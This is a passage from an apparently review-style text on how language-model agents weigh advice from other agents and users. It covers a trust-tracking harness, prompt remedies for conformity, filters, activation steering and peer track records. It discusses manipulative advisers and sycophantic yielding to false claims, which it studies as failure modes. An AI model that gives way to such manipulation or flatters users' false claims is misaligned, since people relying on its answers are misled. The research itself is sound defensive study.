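Robinson and colleagues built a scaffold, which they call a vigilance harness, to make agents use the judgement that the ratings revealed. It splits each decision into separate calls to the model:

1. One call reads the advice and reduces it to a single action, such as the number of a link. This discards the adviser's persuasive wording.
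2. Another call, which never sees the advice, rates that action from −1 to +1.
3. A further call receives the original task with no adviser and chooses an action of its own.
4. The harness uses the rating to update its trust in the adviser, a probability between 0 and 1.
5. It follows the adviser if this trust exceeds the agent's own capability, meaning the share of such tasks the agent solves alone. Otherwise it takes the unadvised action.

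The harness thus rates a source by the content of its advice, without using any feedback on whether the advice turned out well. This is the expectation-based updating that Hahn and colleagues described, and it too works poorly when the agent is confidently wrong.

The trust update follows Bayes' rule. Each rating multiplies the odds that the adviser is trustworthy by some factor, and a step size controls how much each rating counts. Suppose the step size is 0.5, the agent's own capability is 0.7, and trust starts at 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1.

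If the agent rates the first advised action at −0.6, the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1, a trust of 0.41. If it rates the action at +0.6, the odds rise by the same factor to about 1.4 to 1, a trust of 0.59. The agent still ignores the good advice because trust is below 0.7. A second action rated +0.6 raises trust only to 0.67. A third raises it to about 0.75, and the agent starts to follow the advice.

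The update treats good and bad ratings symmetrically, but their effects differ at the starting trust of 0.5. An adviser with that trust has no influence over an agent with a capability of 0.7, so the fall to 0.41 doesn't change what the agent does. In a short task, the agent may finish before a helpful adviser has gained enough trust to influence it. People also tend to underweight advice, but they still move part of the way towards it, whereas this agent ignores an adviser with such low trust.

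The opposite problem would appear if an agent kept its trust over a long relationship. By the same arithmetic, an adviser whose first ten actions were rated +0.6 could then have seven rated −0.6 before trust dropped below 0.7. The agent would follow all seven despite rating each as bad, because the harness compares trust with capability and a single poor rating can't veto an action.

### How much the threshold matters

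Robinson and colleagues normally set the agent's capability to the success rate they had measured without an adviser. They also tried fixed values.

| Capability setting | Success with misleading advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 75.6% |
| Measured rate | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.1% | 65.6% |

At 0.2, the harness follows almost any adviser, and agents almost never succeed when the advice is misleading. Agents without a harness still succeeded 30.6% of the time, so they were already rejecting some of the bad advice.

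The good-advice column doesn't show how much results differed between tasks. At 0.2, agents with good advisers succeeded on every code-merging and commerce task but on only 20.8% of web tasks, compared with 83.3% of web tasks when they had the same advice and no harness. Following an adviser that always recommends the best link should not produce so many failures. One possibility is that the first call sometimes extracted the wrong link from the advice.

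To use the measured rate, an operator has to measure how often the agent succeeds alone on a set of similar tasks with known answers. Setting the value too low is risky because, at 0.5, agents with misleading advisers did 14 points worse than at the measured rate, while those with good advisers did only 2 points better.

### The harness compared with a warning

The researchers compared the harness with a plain warning, which told the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. Under misleading advice, the harness recovered 36.4 points of success, about twice the 18.1 points recovered by the warning. Under good advice, the two reduced success by similar amounts, 17.2 points for the harness and 15.6 for the warning.

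The comparison looks less favourable when it includes an agent with no adviser. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that half of all advisers are misleading.

| | Misleading advice | Good advice | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Adviser, no remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Adviser and warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Adviser and harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |

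With the harness, agents performed about as well as they did alone, whichever kind of adviser they had, so an operator could get nearly the same result by disconnecting the adviser. With an equal mix of good and bad advice, an agent that got the full benefit of the good advice and no harm from the bad would score about 81%.

On these averages, the harness beats both an unprotected adviser and no adviser only when about 32% to 39% of advisers are misleading, and then by less than a point. Below that range the agent does better with an unprotected adviser, and above it with no adviser. But operators rarely know what share of advisers are misleading, and the harness limits the damage from a wrong guess.

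The same figures show roughly how well the agents told good advice from bad. Agents with no remedy gained 69% of the success that good advice could add and lost 57% of the success that bad advice could remove. With the harness, they gained 9% and lost 6%. If these count as rates of yielding to true and false claims, d' is about 0.3 without the harness and 0.2 with it, while c moves from −0.3 to +1.4. The agents with the harness were therefore much less likely to yield to advice of either kind, but no better at telling good from bad. With the warning, agents gained 15% and lost 32%, so they missed most of the benefit of good advice and still suffered much of the harm from bad advice.

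These estimates are crude because they count net changes in success as changes of mind and pool three very different tasks. The harness did better than its average in code merging, where agents using it succeeded 83% of the time with good advice and 63% with misleading advice, compared with 67% when working alone. They kept about half of the benefit and avoided most of the harm, probably because models rated the good pull requests +0.92 on average, which was enough to raise trust quickly.

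In web navigation, even the best links averaged only +0.05, so a helpful adviser could gain almost no trust. Agents with the harness and good advice succeeded on 67% of those tasks, compared with 79% when working alone. Robinson and colleagues repeated the comparison in Sokoban, where models rated bad moves more favourably than they rated bad actions in any of the three main tasks. In Sokoban, the warning protected agents better against misleading advice than the harness did.

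The warning also had uneven effects. In code merging, it recovered less than one point under misleading advice. Grok 4.5 recovered nothing across the three tasks and still lost 13 points under good advice. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 35 points under misleading advice but lost 32 under good advice, which is what a general increase in suspicion would produce. The warning is cheaper, though, because the harness uses more tokens per action, and Robinson and colleagues suggest the warning for expensive models or tasks with little at stake.

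The harness does not use all the information in the ratings. An agent could rate both the advised action and its own choice and take whichever scored higher, without waiting for trust to build up. It could then benefit from a new adviser's first recommendation, and it would not accept a bad action just because the adviser had a good reputation. This might work even on websites, where the models rated the best links at only +0.05 but the bad ones at −0.62.

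## Trials of warnings, reflection and filters

Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions takes far fewer resources than running a harness, but it has mostly made agents harder to persuade. With Robinson and colleagues' warning, agents lost most of the benefit of good advice, and Basta and colleagues' evidence instruction improved discrimination in only one of three models. Better wording might still work. Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies on the same questions, each with peers who were right and peers who were wrong.

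### What makes models give way

The study used 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. It then saw the question again in a new prompt that left out its first answer but reported the answers of one or more other AI assistants. There were 19 versions of the prompt and more than a million graded answers.

The questions came from three datasets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. GPQA has much harder multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SimpleQA has factual questions with short answers and no options to choose from.

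The table shows how often wrong peers led a model to replace its correct answer with theirs.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stating the answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

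When four wrong peers made a model drop a correct answer, the model switched to the peers' answer 84 to 89% of the time, so the models were adopting a claim and not just getting confused. Peers were less persuasive when they asserted certainty than when they simply stated the answer, and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason. Hussain and Nielbo infer that models treat a reason as evidence. But the reason was only that the answer fitted the standard interpretation, which is not evidence, and a discriminating model would have ignored it.

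Models differed widely in how often they conformed. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned 1.8% of correct answers in Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and 83.7% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat. Size did not explain the differences, since conformity had a correlation of only 0.01 with active parameters (the ones a model uses for each word). Knowledge partly explained them, since models that were more accurate alone conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64. Across the 57 subjects the correlation was −0.92, so models conformed most in the subjects they knew least about.

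Some of the correct answers that models abandon are lucky guesses, which they have no basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12% of the correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. To reduce the effect of guessing, they looked only at answers that a model had also kept when a single peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

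General knowledge doesn't help much when a question depends on one isolated fact. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest model on both multiple-choice datasets, yet it gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. Models conformed more on SimpleQA when the answer was a number (77.5%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%), perhaps because a wrong number is harder to rule out.

### Six remedies

Two of the remedies come from a 2025 study of conformity by Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues. In "Devil's Advocate", one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer from the other three. "Question Distillation" tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the other assistants framed their answers. Two more come from Weng and colleagues' BenchForm study. "Empowered Persona" tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert who does not defer to others just because they agree. "Reflection"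 tells it to reconsider the question on its merits before answering.

Hussain and Nielbo designed the last two themselves. "Anchored Reconsideration" tells the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason the peers are right. "Reasoning first" tells the model to work through the question step by step before answering, and gives it up to 2,048 tokens to do so.

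The table shows results on MMLU when all four peers agree or, under Devil's Advocate, when three of them do. Discrimination (d') and readiness to concede (c) are rough estimates from the two averages, calculated on the assumption that every lost correct answer was a case of yielding.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
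| Devil's Advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Question Distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Empowered Persona | 79.4% | 50.1% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning first | 77.5% | 61.8% | 1.06 | 0.23 |

Reflection increased resistance the most, by 7.9 points, but reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. If accepting a wrong claim is as bad as rejecting a correct one, reflection helps only when the peers are wrong in more than about two thirds of disagreements.

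Across the first five remedies and the unmodified prompt, receptivity falls as resistance rises, and the relationship is roughly linear. A straight line accounts for 88% of the variation between these six points on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Six points are few, but when each model is analyzed separately, the same downward trend appears in 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and in all 23 on the other datasets.

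Signal detection theory predicts this pattern when an instruction raises the threshold for yielding and leaves discrimination unchanged. Raising resistance then lowers receptivity, along a curve that is nearly straight over a short range. Reflection did slightly worse than a pure change of threshold would have. It raised resistance to 82.8% and left receptivity at 44%, whereas a threshold change with the same resistance would have left receptivity at about 49%. All six remedies lowered d', the measure of discrimination, on GPQA, where it was only about 0.3 to begin with.

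Devil's Advocate had little effect overall, and it reduced resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU. A dissenter who gave the correct answer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced participants' errors. The models seem to have benefited from hearing the right answer but not from the break in unanimity.

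The tests of Reflection and Anchored Reconsideration were somewhat unfair. On multiple-choice questions, almost every model had to answer immediately with a single letter, so it had no room to reconsider. Under Anchored Reconsideration, models were told not to change an answer that the prompt did not show them. An agent in a real debate can usually see its own answer and has some space to think, so it might do better.

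The models in this study are open and mostly mid-sized, but a similar trade-off appears in newer commercial ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They attributed each claim either to the user or to a supposedly reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, and made half of the claims correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of the reliable sources' claims, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test that measured only sycophancy would therefore rank Opus far above Sonnet without showing how rarely Opus accepted well-supported corrections.

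Shapira and colleagues then added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These also made models less likely to believe the reliable sources, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87. The adoption rates pool true and false claims, so d' can't be calculated from them. They do show that a warning about one kind of speaker can reduce trust in speakers it doesn't mention.

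### Why reasoning first helped in some subjects

Reasoning first was the only remedy that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, by 2.6 and 2.2 points respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant. The results were clearer when Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 subjects in which a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, from the 37 that mostly require recall, such as history and law.

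| Subjects | Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | No remedy | 70.7% | 62.9% | 0.87 |
| Derivable | Reasoning first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 1.37 |
| Recall | No remedy | 76.3% | 57.9% | 0.92 |
| Recall | Reasoning first | 77.1% | 56.7% | 0.91 |

In the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. For example, a model that works out that a ball lands after two seconds has reason to keep that answer if its peers say three, or to switch to it if it first said three and its peers say two. Both gains depend on the derivation usually being right.

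The other datasets don't meet that condition. Answers to SimpleQA questions can't be derived. GPQA answers often can, but these models answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, and a failed derivation is poor evidence. On both datasets, reasoning made the models more resistant but less receptive, much as the other remedies did.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, which makes a chance finding more likely. They gave their written rule to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects. The gain in receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

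A bigger gap in the design is that the models never reasoned about the questions without peers. Their first answers were immediate, so reasoning would have corrected some of them even if nobody had disagreed. Part of the 9.6-point gain may therefore come from solving the question rather than judging the peers' claim. This matters little to an operator who only wants correct answers, but that operator should also test an agent that reasons without seeing its peers, to check whether the peers improve accuracy at all.

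Qu and colleagues had their models reason before both the first and second answers, and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced beneficial revision. The two results are compatible, because a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer is unlikely to find the error by reasoning again with the first argument still in its context.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) varied only how much a model could write before giving its final answer. Four small open models answered a question immediately, and a user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones on MMLU. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. If both changes count as yielding to the user, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. On school science questions, longer replies raised the share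 of wrong answers corrected from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers abandoned stayed at 3.6%.

The user in Lee's test never proposed another answer, so a model that changed its answer was reworking the question rather than accepting a claim. The result still suggests that tests that require short replies make the trade-off look more rigid than it is. Lee also told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but with short replies this had no measurable effect on either rate.

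### Filtering revisions afterwards

An operator could instead let agents revise freely and then undo the harmful revisions. Yibo Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that such a filter can work no better than the agent's ability to recognize when it was right.

When a question has only one right answer, an agent that changes a right answer must end up with a wrong one, so the revision is harmful. Changing a wrong answer can't be harmful, because there was no right answer to lose. The harmful revisions are therefore exactly those where the first answer was right. Among revised answers, any score that separates harmful revisions from the rest separates right first answers from wrong ones equally well, so a filter can't do better than the best possible judge of the first answers that uses the same signals.

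Hu counts every move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong. The proof still holds under a narrower definition that requires the new answer to be correct, because that definition only excludes some cases. The measurements could change, however.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from a hand to the ice cube it is holding. Three peers claimed the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. To undo this switch but keep switches that correct a mistake, a filter needs some sign that the first answer was right. Hu calls such a sign self-knowledge.

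### How well models know when they are right

Hu measured self-knowledge with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a signal, such as the model's confidence, is higher for a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than for a randomly chosen one that it answered wrongly. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a summary of how many peers had chosen another option, then answered again with its first answer still in view. The table compares how well the best signal identified correct first answers with how well it separated harmful from beneficial revisions.

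| Model | School science: right answers | School science: revisions | Misconceptions: right answers | Misconceptions: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Separating revisions was no easier than recognising right answers, except for Gemma on school science. Gemma made only 35 revisions there, so its score of 0.86 is imprecise. That score also doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof compares the two tasks only on revised answers, while the table's figures for recognising right answers cover all questions.

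The AUROC averaged about 0.72 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, which corresponds to a d' between about 0.5 and 1.7. If the scores for harmful and beneficial revisions follow normal curves with equal spread, as the calculation of d' assumes, a filter with the average AUROC that blocks 95% of harmful revisions also blocks about 80% of beneficial ones. At 0.89, the best value Hu found, it would still block almost half of the beneficial ones.

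Hu tried several ways to build a better filter. A probe trained on the models' activations reached 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as the models' self-knowledge. Combining three confidence signals did no better than using the best one alone. A classifier that read a model's explanation of its own revision scored 0.46, no better than chance, so these explanations would not help an operator decide whether to undo a revision.

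Larger models had the same limit. In the Qwen2.5 series, AUROC on school science levelled off between 0.73 and 0.83 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest model scored only 0.67 on common misconceptions. On mathematics problems without answer options, two of the smaller models scored between 0.58 and 0.85. These figures come from the best signals Hu could find, so they show how hard filtering is now. A better way of reading a model might raise them.

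### Steering a model's activations

An operator with access to a model's internals could try to change the revisions directly. Hu took the average difference between the model's activations for right and wrong first answers and added it to the activations during the second answer, at various strengths. If the model could use this signal selectively, harmful revisions should have become rarer while beneficial ones stayed as common.

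At moderate strengths, the two kinds of revision rose and fell together. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the changes in their rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. A vector derived by a different method gave the same result.

Part of this agreement was almost inevitable. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B changed 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, so mild steering left both rates near their maximum. At the highest strength, harmful revisions fell by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30, which raises d' from about 0.3 to 0.9. Hu rejects this setting because it loses so many beneficial revisions, but it did make the model better at telling true claims from false ones. This was only one small model, and Llama showed no comparable improvement at the same strength.

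Other researchers have also struggled to make steering selective. Lee found a setting that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but corrections of wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, and the models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that removing the overlap between the direction for yielding without evidence and the direction for updating on evidence made steering modestly more selective in some models.

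In the most informative test, Lee applied steering only where a separate predictor judged the first answer to be right. The predictors reached an AUROC of 0.81, and the best version raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same steering raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Lack of self-knowledge therefore prevented most of the possible gain, as Hu's argument predicts.

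### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Hu also had groups of 6 to 24 agents answer alone, then revise over three rounds after seeing the group's answers. Depending on the run, groups that began mostly right ended with the right answer in 94 to 100% of cases on school science and 71 to 100% on common misconceptions. Groups that began mostly wrong ended with the right answer in at most 36% of cases, and in some runs never.

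A simple formula predicts where the outcome changes. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer. Let μ be the share of wrong agents that favour the most popular wrong answer, and let r be the wrong agents' average confidence divided by the right agents'. If everyone adopts the answer with the most confidence behind it, the right answer wins when p is greater than (1 − p)μr. The turning point is:

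p* = μr/(1 + μr)

In Hu's data, μ averaged 0.61 and r averaged 0.95, which puts the predicted turning point at about 37%. The real groups' turning point was roughly the same. The right answer can win with fewer than half of the agents because the agents who are wrong don't all choose the same answer.

Hu calls the collapse below this point a cliff, but a vote on the agents' first answers would also have been wrong in most of these cases. Discussion didn't correct the group's errors, and it removed the disagreement that might have alerted an operator.

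Adding agents made no difference. A group that mixed three model families was less accurate than its best member in every run, and agents in a correct minority lost to the majority 71 to 100% of the time, though few questions qualified for this test. Hu then added a hypothetical filter to the mathematical model. Among groups that started at least four to one against the right answer, 41% still agreed on a wrong answer when the filter had an AUROC of 0.89. The filter needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to nearly eliminate these wrong agreements.

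Hu recommends avoiding unanimous panels, because wrong peers who all agreed caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. This remedy is weaker than it seems, because Hu did not report how mixed panels affect beneficial revisions, and Qu and colleagues' models made fewer beneficial revisions when other peers disagreed with the correct ones.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof holds for any filter, but the measured limit applies only to signals from the model that made the revision. A filter with other information can do better. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule a two-to-one majority among three different models. The classifier used the full debate record, including who had changed position, who had introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning.

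The minority was right in 25.5% of the splits. In cases where overruling the majority affected correctness, the classifier was right to do so 81.2% of the time. A language model judging the same debates did more harm than good. He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each dataset, so its precision would probably be lower on a new task. Even so, a debate evidently contains useful evidence that no single participant's confidence captures.

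The peers in Hu's study also gave no reasons. An agent can learn something new about the question from a good reason, which would help it judge its first answer. It is less clear whether current models benefit in this way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that relevant reasons from peers helped debaters no more than irrelevant ones, which suggests that the models made little use of what the reasons said.

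Most of Hu's models are small and date from 2024, and newer models may be better at detecting their own errors. The GPT-6 models in Basta and colleagues' study had a d' between 1.5 and 1.8, or an AUROC of roughly 0.86 to 0.90, which is at the top of Hu's range. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models with their accuracy. It found that models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned more, but that newer models did not always do better than older ones.

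Language models still judge their own abilities poorly on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to predict its success on 87 mathematical conjectures. The model greatly overestimated its chances, predicting a 61.7% chance of success on average but resolving 10.3% of the conjectures, though it ranked them moderately well (AUROC 0.714). These results are based on about nine solved problems, and predicting success before an attempt is a different task from judging a finished answer.

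The gain from reasoning is consistent with Hu's argument. Hu took confidence signals from quick answers, and the first answers in Hussain and Nielbo's study were also quick. Working through the problem gives the model evidence that the quick answer lacked, before it decides whether to revise. A filter applied afterwards can use only the signals that remain. Hu therefore recommends adding information before a revision, for example by solving the problem again, looking up a source or running a tool.

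Timing also affected an outside check in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026). Seven models judged whether 291 programs were correct, and Shu replaced each model's vote in turn with the result of running some of the program's tests. Before the judges had seen one another's votes, the replacement changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, each time correcting an error. After one round of debate, it never changed the decision. By then unanimity had risen from 39.5% to 95.2%, with almost no change in accuracy, and a single vote can only overturn a four-to-three majority. Asking the judges to look again, without showing them their peers' votes, produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity.

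## Trials of track records, independent checks and training

An agent can't reliably tell from its own confidence which revisions to undo, so researchers have also tried to give agents better evidence. They have shown agents how their peers answered earlier questions, let them check claims against files and tests, and trained them to use this evidence.

### Models that ignored their peers' records

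*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models learn to use a track record without help. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered maths or programming questions. With each question, they saw answers from two peers and those peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct final answers.

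Training mostly raised accuracy. Zhou and colleagues changed the peers at test time to find out what the models had learned. In one test, the peers swapped roles on the final question, so the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. In another, both peers were wrong.

| Model and task | One peer right, as in training | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
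| Qwen, maths, with peers' reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, programming, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama, programming, with peers' reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

A model that relied on the records should have done much worse after the swap. The small changes suggest that the models mostly ignored the records and chose whichever current answer looked better. When both answers were wrong, the models were usually wrong too. Qwen solved 64.9% of the maths questions when it trained and worked without peers, so it probably could have answered many of the questions it missed.

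The training setup encouraged this, because one peer was right on every training question and the models never had a reason to doubt both. The collapse may therefore reflect this kind of training more than language models in general. The test was also small. The maths percentages fit a set of 37 questions, in which case 5.4% is two correct answers.

### Judging peers before seeing their answers

Epistemic Context Learning, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed in response, splits the decision into two stages:

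1. The model sees only the peers' past answers and writes an assessment of each peer. It doesn't yet see the current question or anyone's answer to it.
2. The model receives its assessment in place of the history, along with the current question and the peers' answers, and then gives its own answer.

This helped even without training. When peers gave only their answers, Qwen's accuracy on programming rose from 50.0% to 75.7%. Training both stages on the final answer added little, because that reward is a very indirect measure of the assessment's quality.

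Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the first stage its own reward. The model must end its assessment by naming the peer it judges most trustworthy, and it receives 1 point if that peer is the reliable one and 0 otherwise. With this reward, Qwen reached 81.1% on maths and 89.2% on programming, compared with 73.0% and 75.7% after ordinary single-stage training. When the peers also showed their reasoning, it reached 100% on both.

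When the model did everything in a single stage, the same reward lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on maths and from 75.7% to 55.4% on programming. In training, the reliable peer also had the right answer to the current question, so the model could earn the reward by naming whichever peer's current answer looked best, without consulting the record. Hiding the current answers during the first stage removes this shortcut.

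The history doesn't include the correct answers to the earlier questions, so the model must judge which peer was right. Its view of a peer is therefore only as good as its own knowledge of those questions. This is the expectation-based updating that Hahn and colleagues described, applied to past answers instead of the current one.

### Results with honest and deceptive peers

The main trial used four peers and harder questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The honest peers were four real models of very different ability, the strongest of which was Gemini 3 Flash. In the deceptive condition, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models and used the larger ones without further training. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro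 when peers gave their reasoning.

| Model | Alone | Honest peers, no history | Honest peers, two stages | Deceptive peers, no history | Deceptive peers, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
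| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Models did better with deceptive peers than with honest ones because the reliable peer in the deceptive condition was never wrong, so a model that identified it could copy its answers. Qwen3-4B named the right peer 98.9% of the time and would have scored 98.9% by copying, well above the 90.0% it achieved by weighing the answers itself. In the honest condition, even the best peer made mistakes. It could also give Gemini 3 Pro little new information, probably because the two models come from the same family and have much the same knowledge.

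The small models often failed to identify the reliable peer on GPQA. Qwen3-4B named it about half the time and Qwen3-8B about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They presumably knew too little to tell which past answers were right. A track record is therefore least useful on the subjects where the agent most needs help, if the agent has to grade the past answers itself. An operator can avoid this problem by logging which answers turned out to be correct.

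In some cases, training also helped less than the two-stage structure. When deceptive peers gave their reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro both before and after training. When honest peers gave only answers, training lowered its score from 82.2% to 71.1%.

Many of these differences could be due to chance, because the test sets had only 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. A score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points on the MMLU-Pro set and 11 on the GPQA set. GPT-5.2's gain with honest peers amounts to one more correct answer.

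The records were also much clearer than real ones. In the deceptive condition, every peer had answered either all or none of the past questions correctly, so two past questions were enough to produce most of the benefit. Real colleagues differ less. If one peer is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the better one will have the better record after five questions only about half the time. They will tie in 27% of cases, and the worse peer will be ahead in 23%.

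### When the trusted peer is wrong

Once models relied on records, peers that had earned their trust could mislead them. Zhou and colleagues repeated the role swap with the two-stage method. On GPQA with answers only, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, well below the 90.0% it scored alone. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%. The researchers reasonably take such drops as confirmation that the models now use the records, but the drops also show how much accuracy a model could lose when a trusted peer misleads it once.

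Following the trusted peer can be sound reasoning. Under the standard formula, five right answers out of five give an expected reliability of 86%. If a question has four options, and the peer's errors and the agent's own doubts are both spread evenly over the alternatives, the agent should switch to the peer's answer whenever it is less than 86% sure of its own. The agent can't tell from the record that the peer will be wrong this time.

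The agent's own answer can sometimes give that warning. In a further test, the second stage also included reasoning the model had produced without seeing its peers' responses. The table shows accuracy on GPQA when the peers were deceptive and gave only answers.

| Model | Alone | One peer right | All peers wrong | One peer right, own reasoning included | All peers wrong, own reasoning included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
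| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 45.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 100.0% | 55.0% |

In all three models, the added reasoning reduced the damage from wrong peers without reducing the benefit of a right one. A warning usually improves one at the expense of the other, so this suggests the models got better at telling right peers from wrong ones, though 40 questions are too few to establish it. Consulting the peers could still do more harm than good. On these figures, Gemini gains from it only if all the peers are wrong on fewer than about 12% of questions, or 22% with its own reasoning included.

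### Past agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Agents may also trust peers merely for having agreed with them before. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tests this with KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest in which a model sees three to six other players' answers to four earlier questions and then to the current one. The contest varies how often the players agreed with the model on the earlier questions, regardless of who was right. On the current question, each player repeats the model's own answer, gives a plausible alternative, or gives the correct answer (or the least plausible wrong option, if the model was already right).

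For Qwen2.5-14B, the last kind of player had these effects:

| Past agreement with the model | Keeps its correct answer | Corrects its wrong answer | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.6% | 67.1% | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Always | 51.2% | 72.5% | 0.6 | −0.3 |

A peer's past agreement with the model made the model much more likely to accept the peer's wrong answers and slightly more likely to accept its correct ones, so the model got worse at telling the two apart. Past agreement does carry some information about accuracy, since a peer that agrees with a mostly accurate model is probably accurate too.

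Song and colleagues then tried to train this weakness out of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to copy the correct answers to quiz rounds. In reinforcement learning, they let the models reason first and rewarded correct answers, using questions with or without the other players. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on 334 hard reasoning questions.

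| Training | Alone | With other players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.0% | 44.9% |
| Reinforcement, no players in training | 86.5% | 73.1% |
| Reinforcement, players in training | 86.5% | 82.3% |

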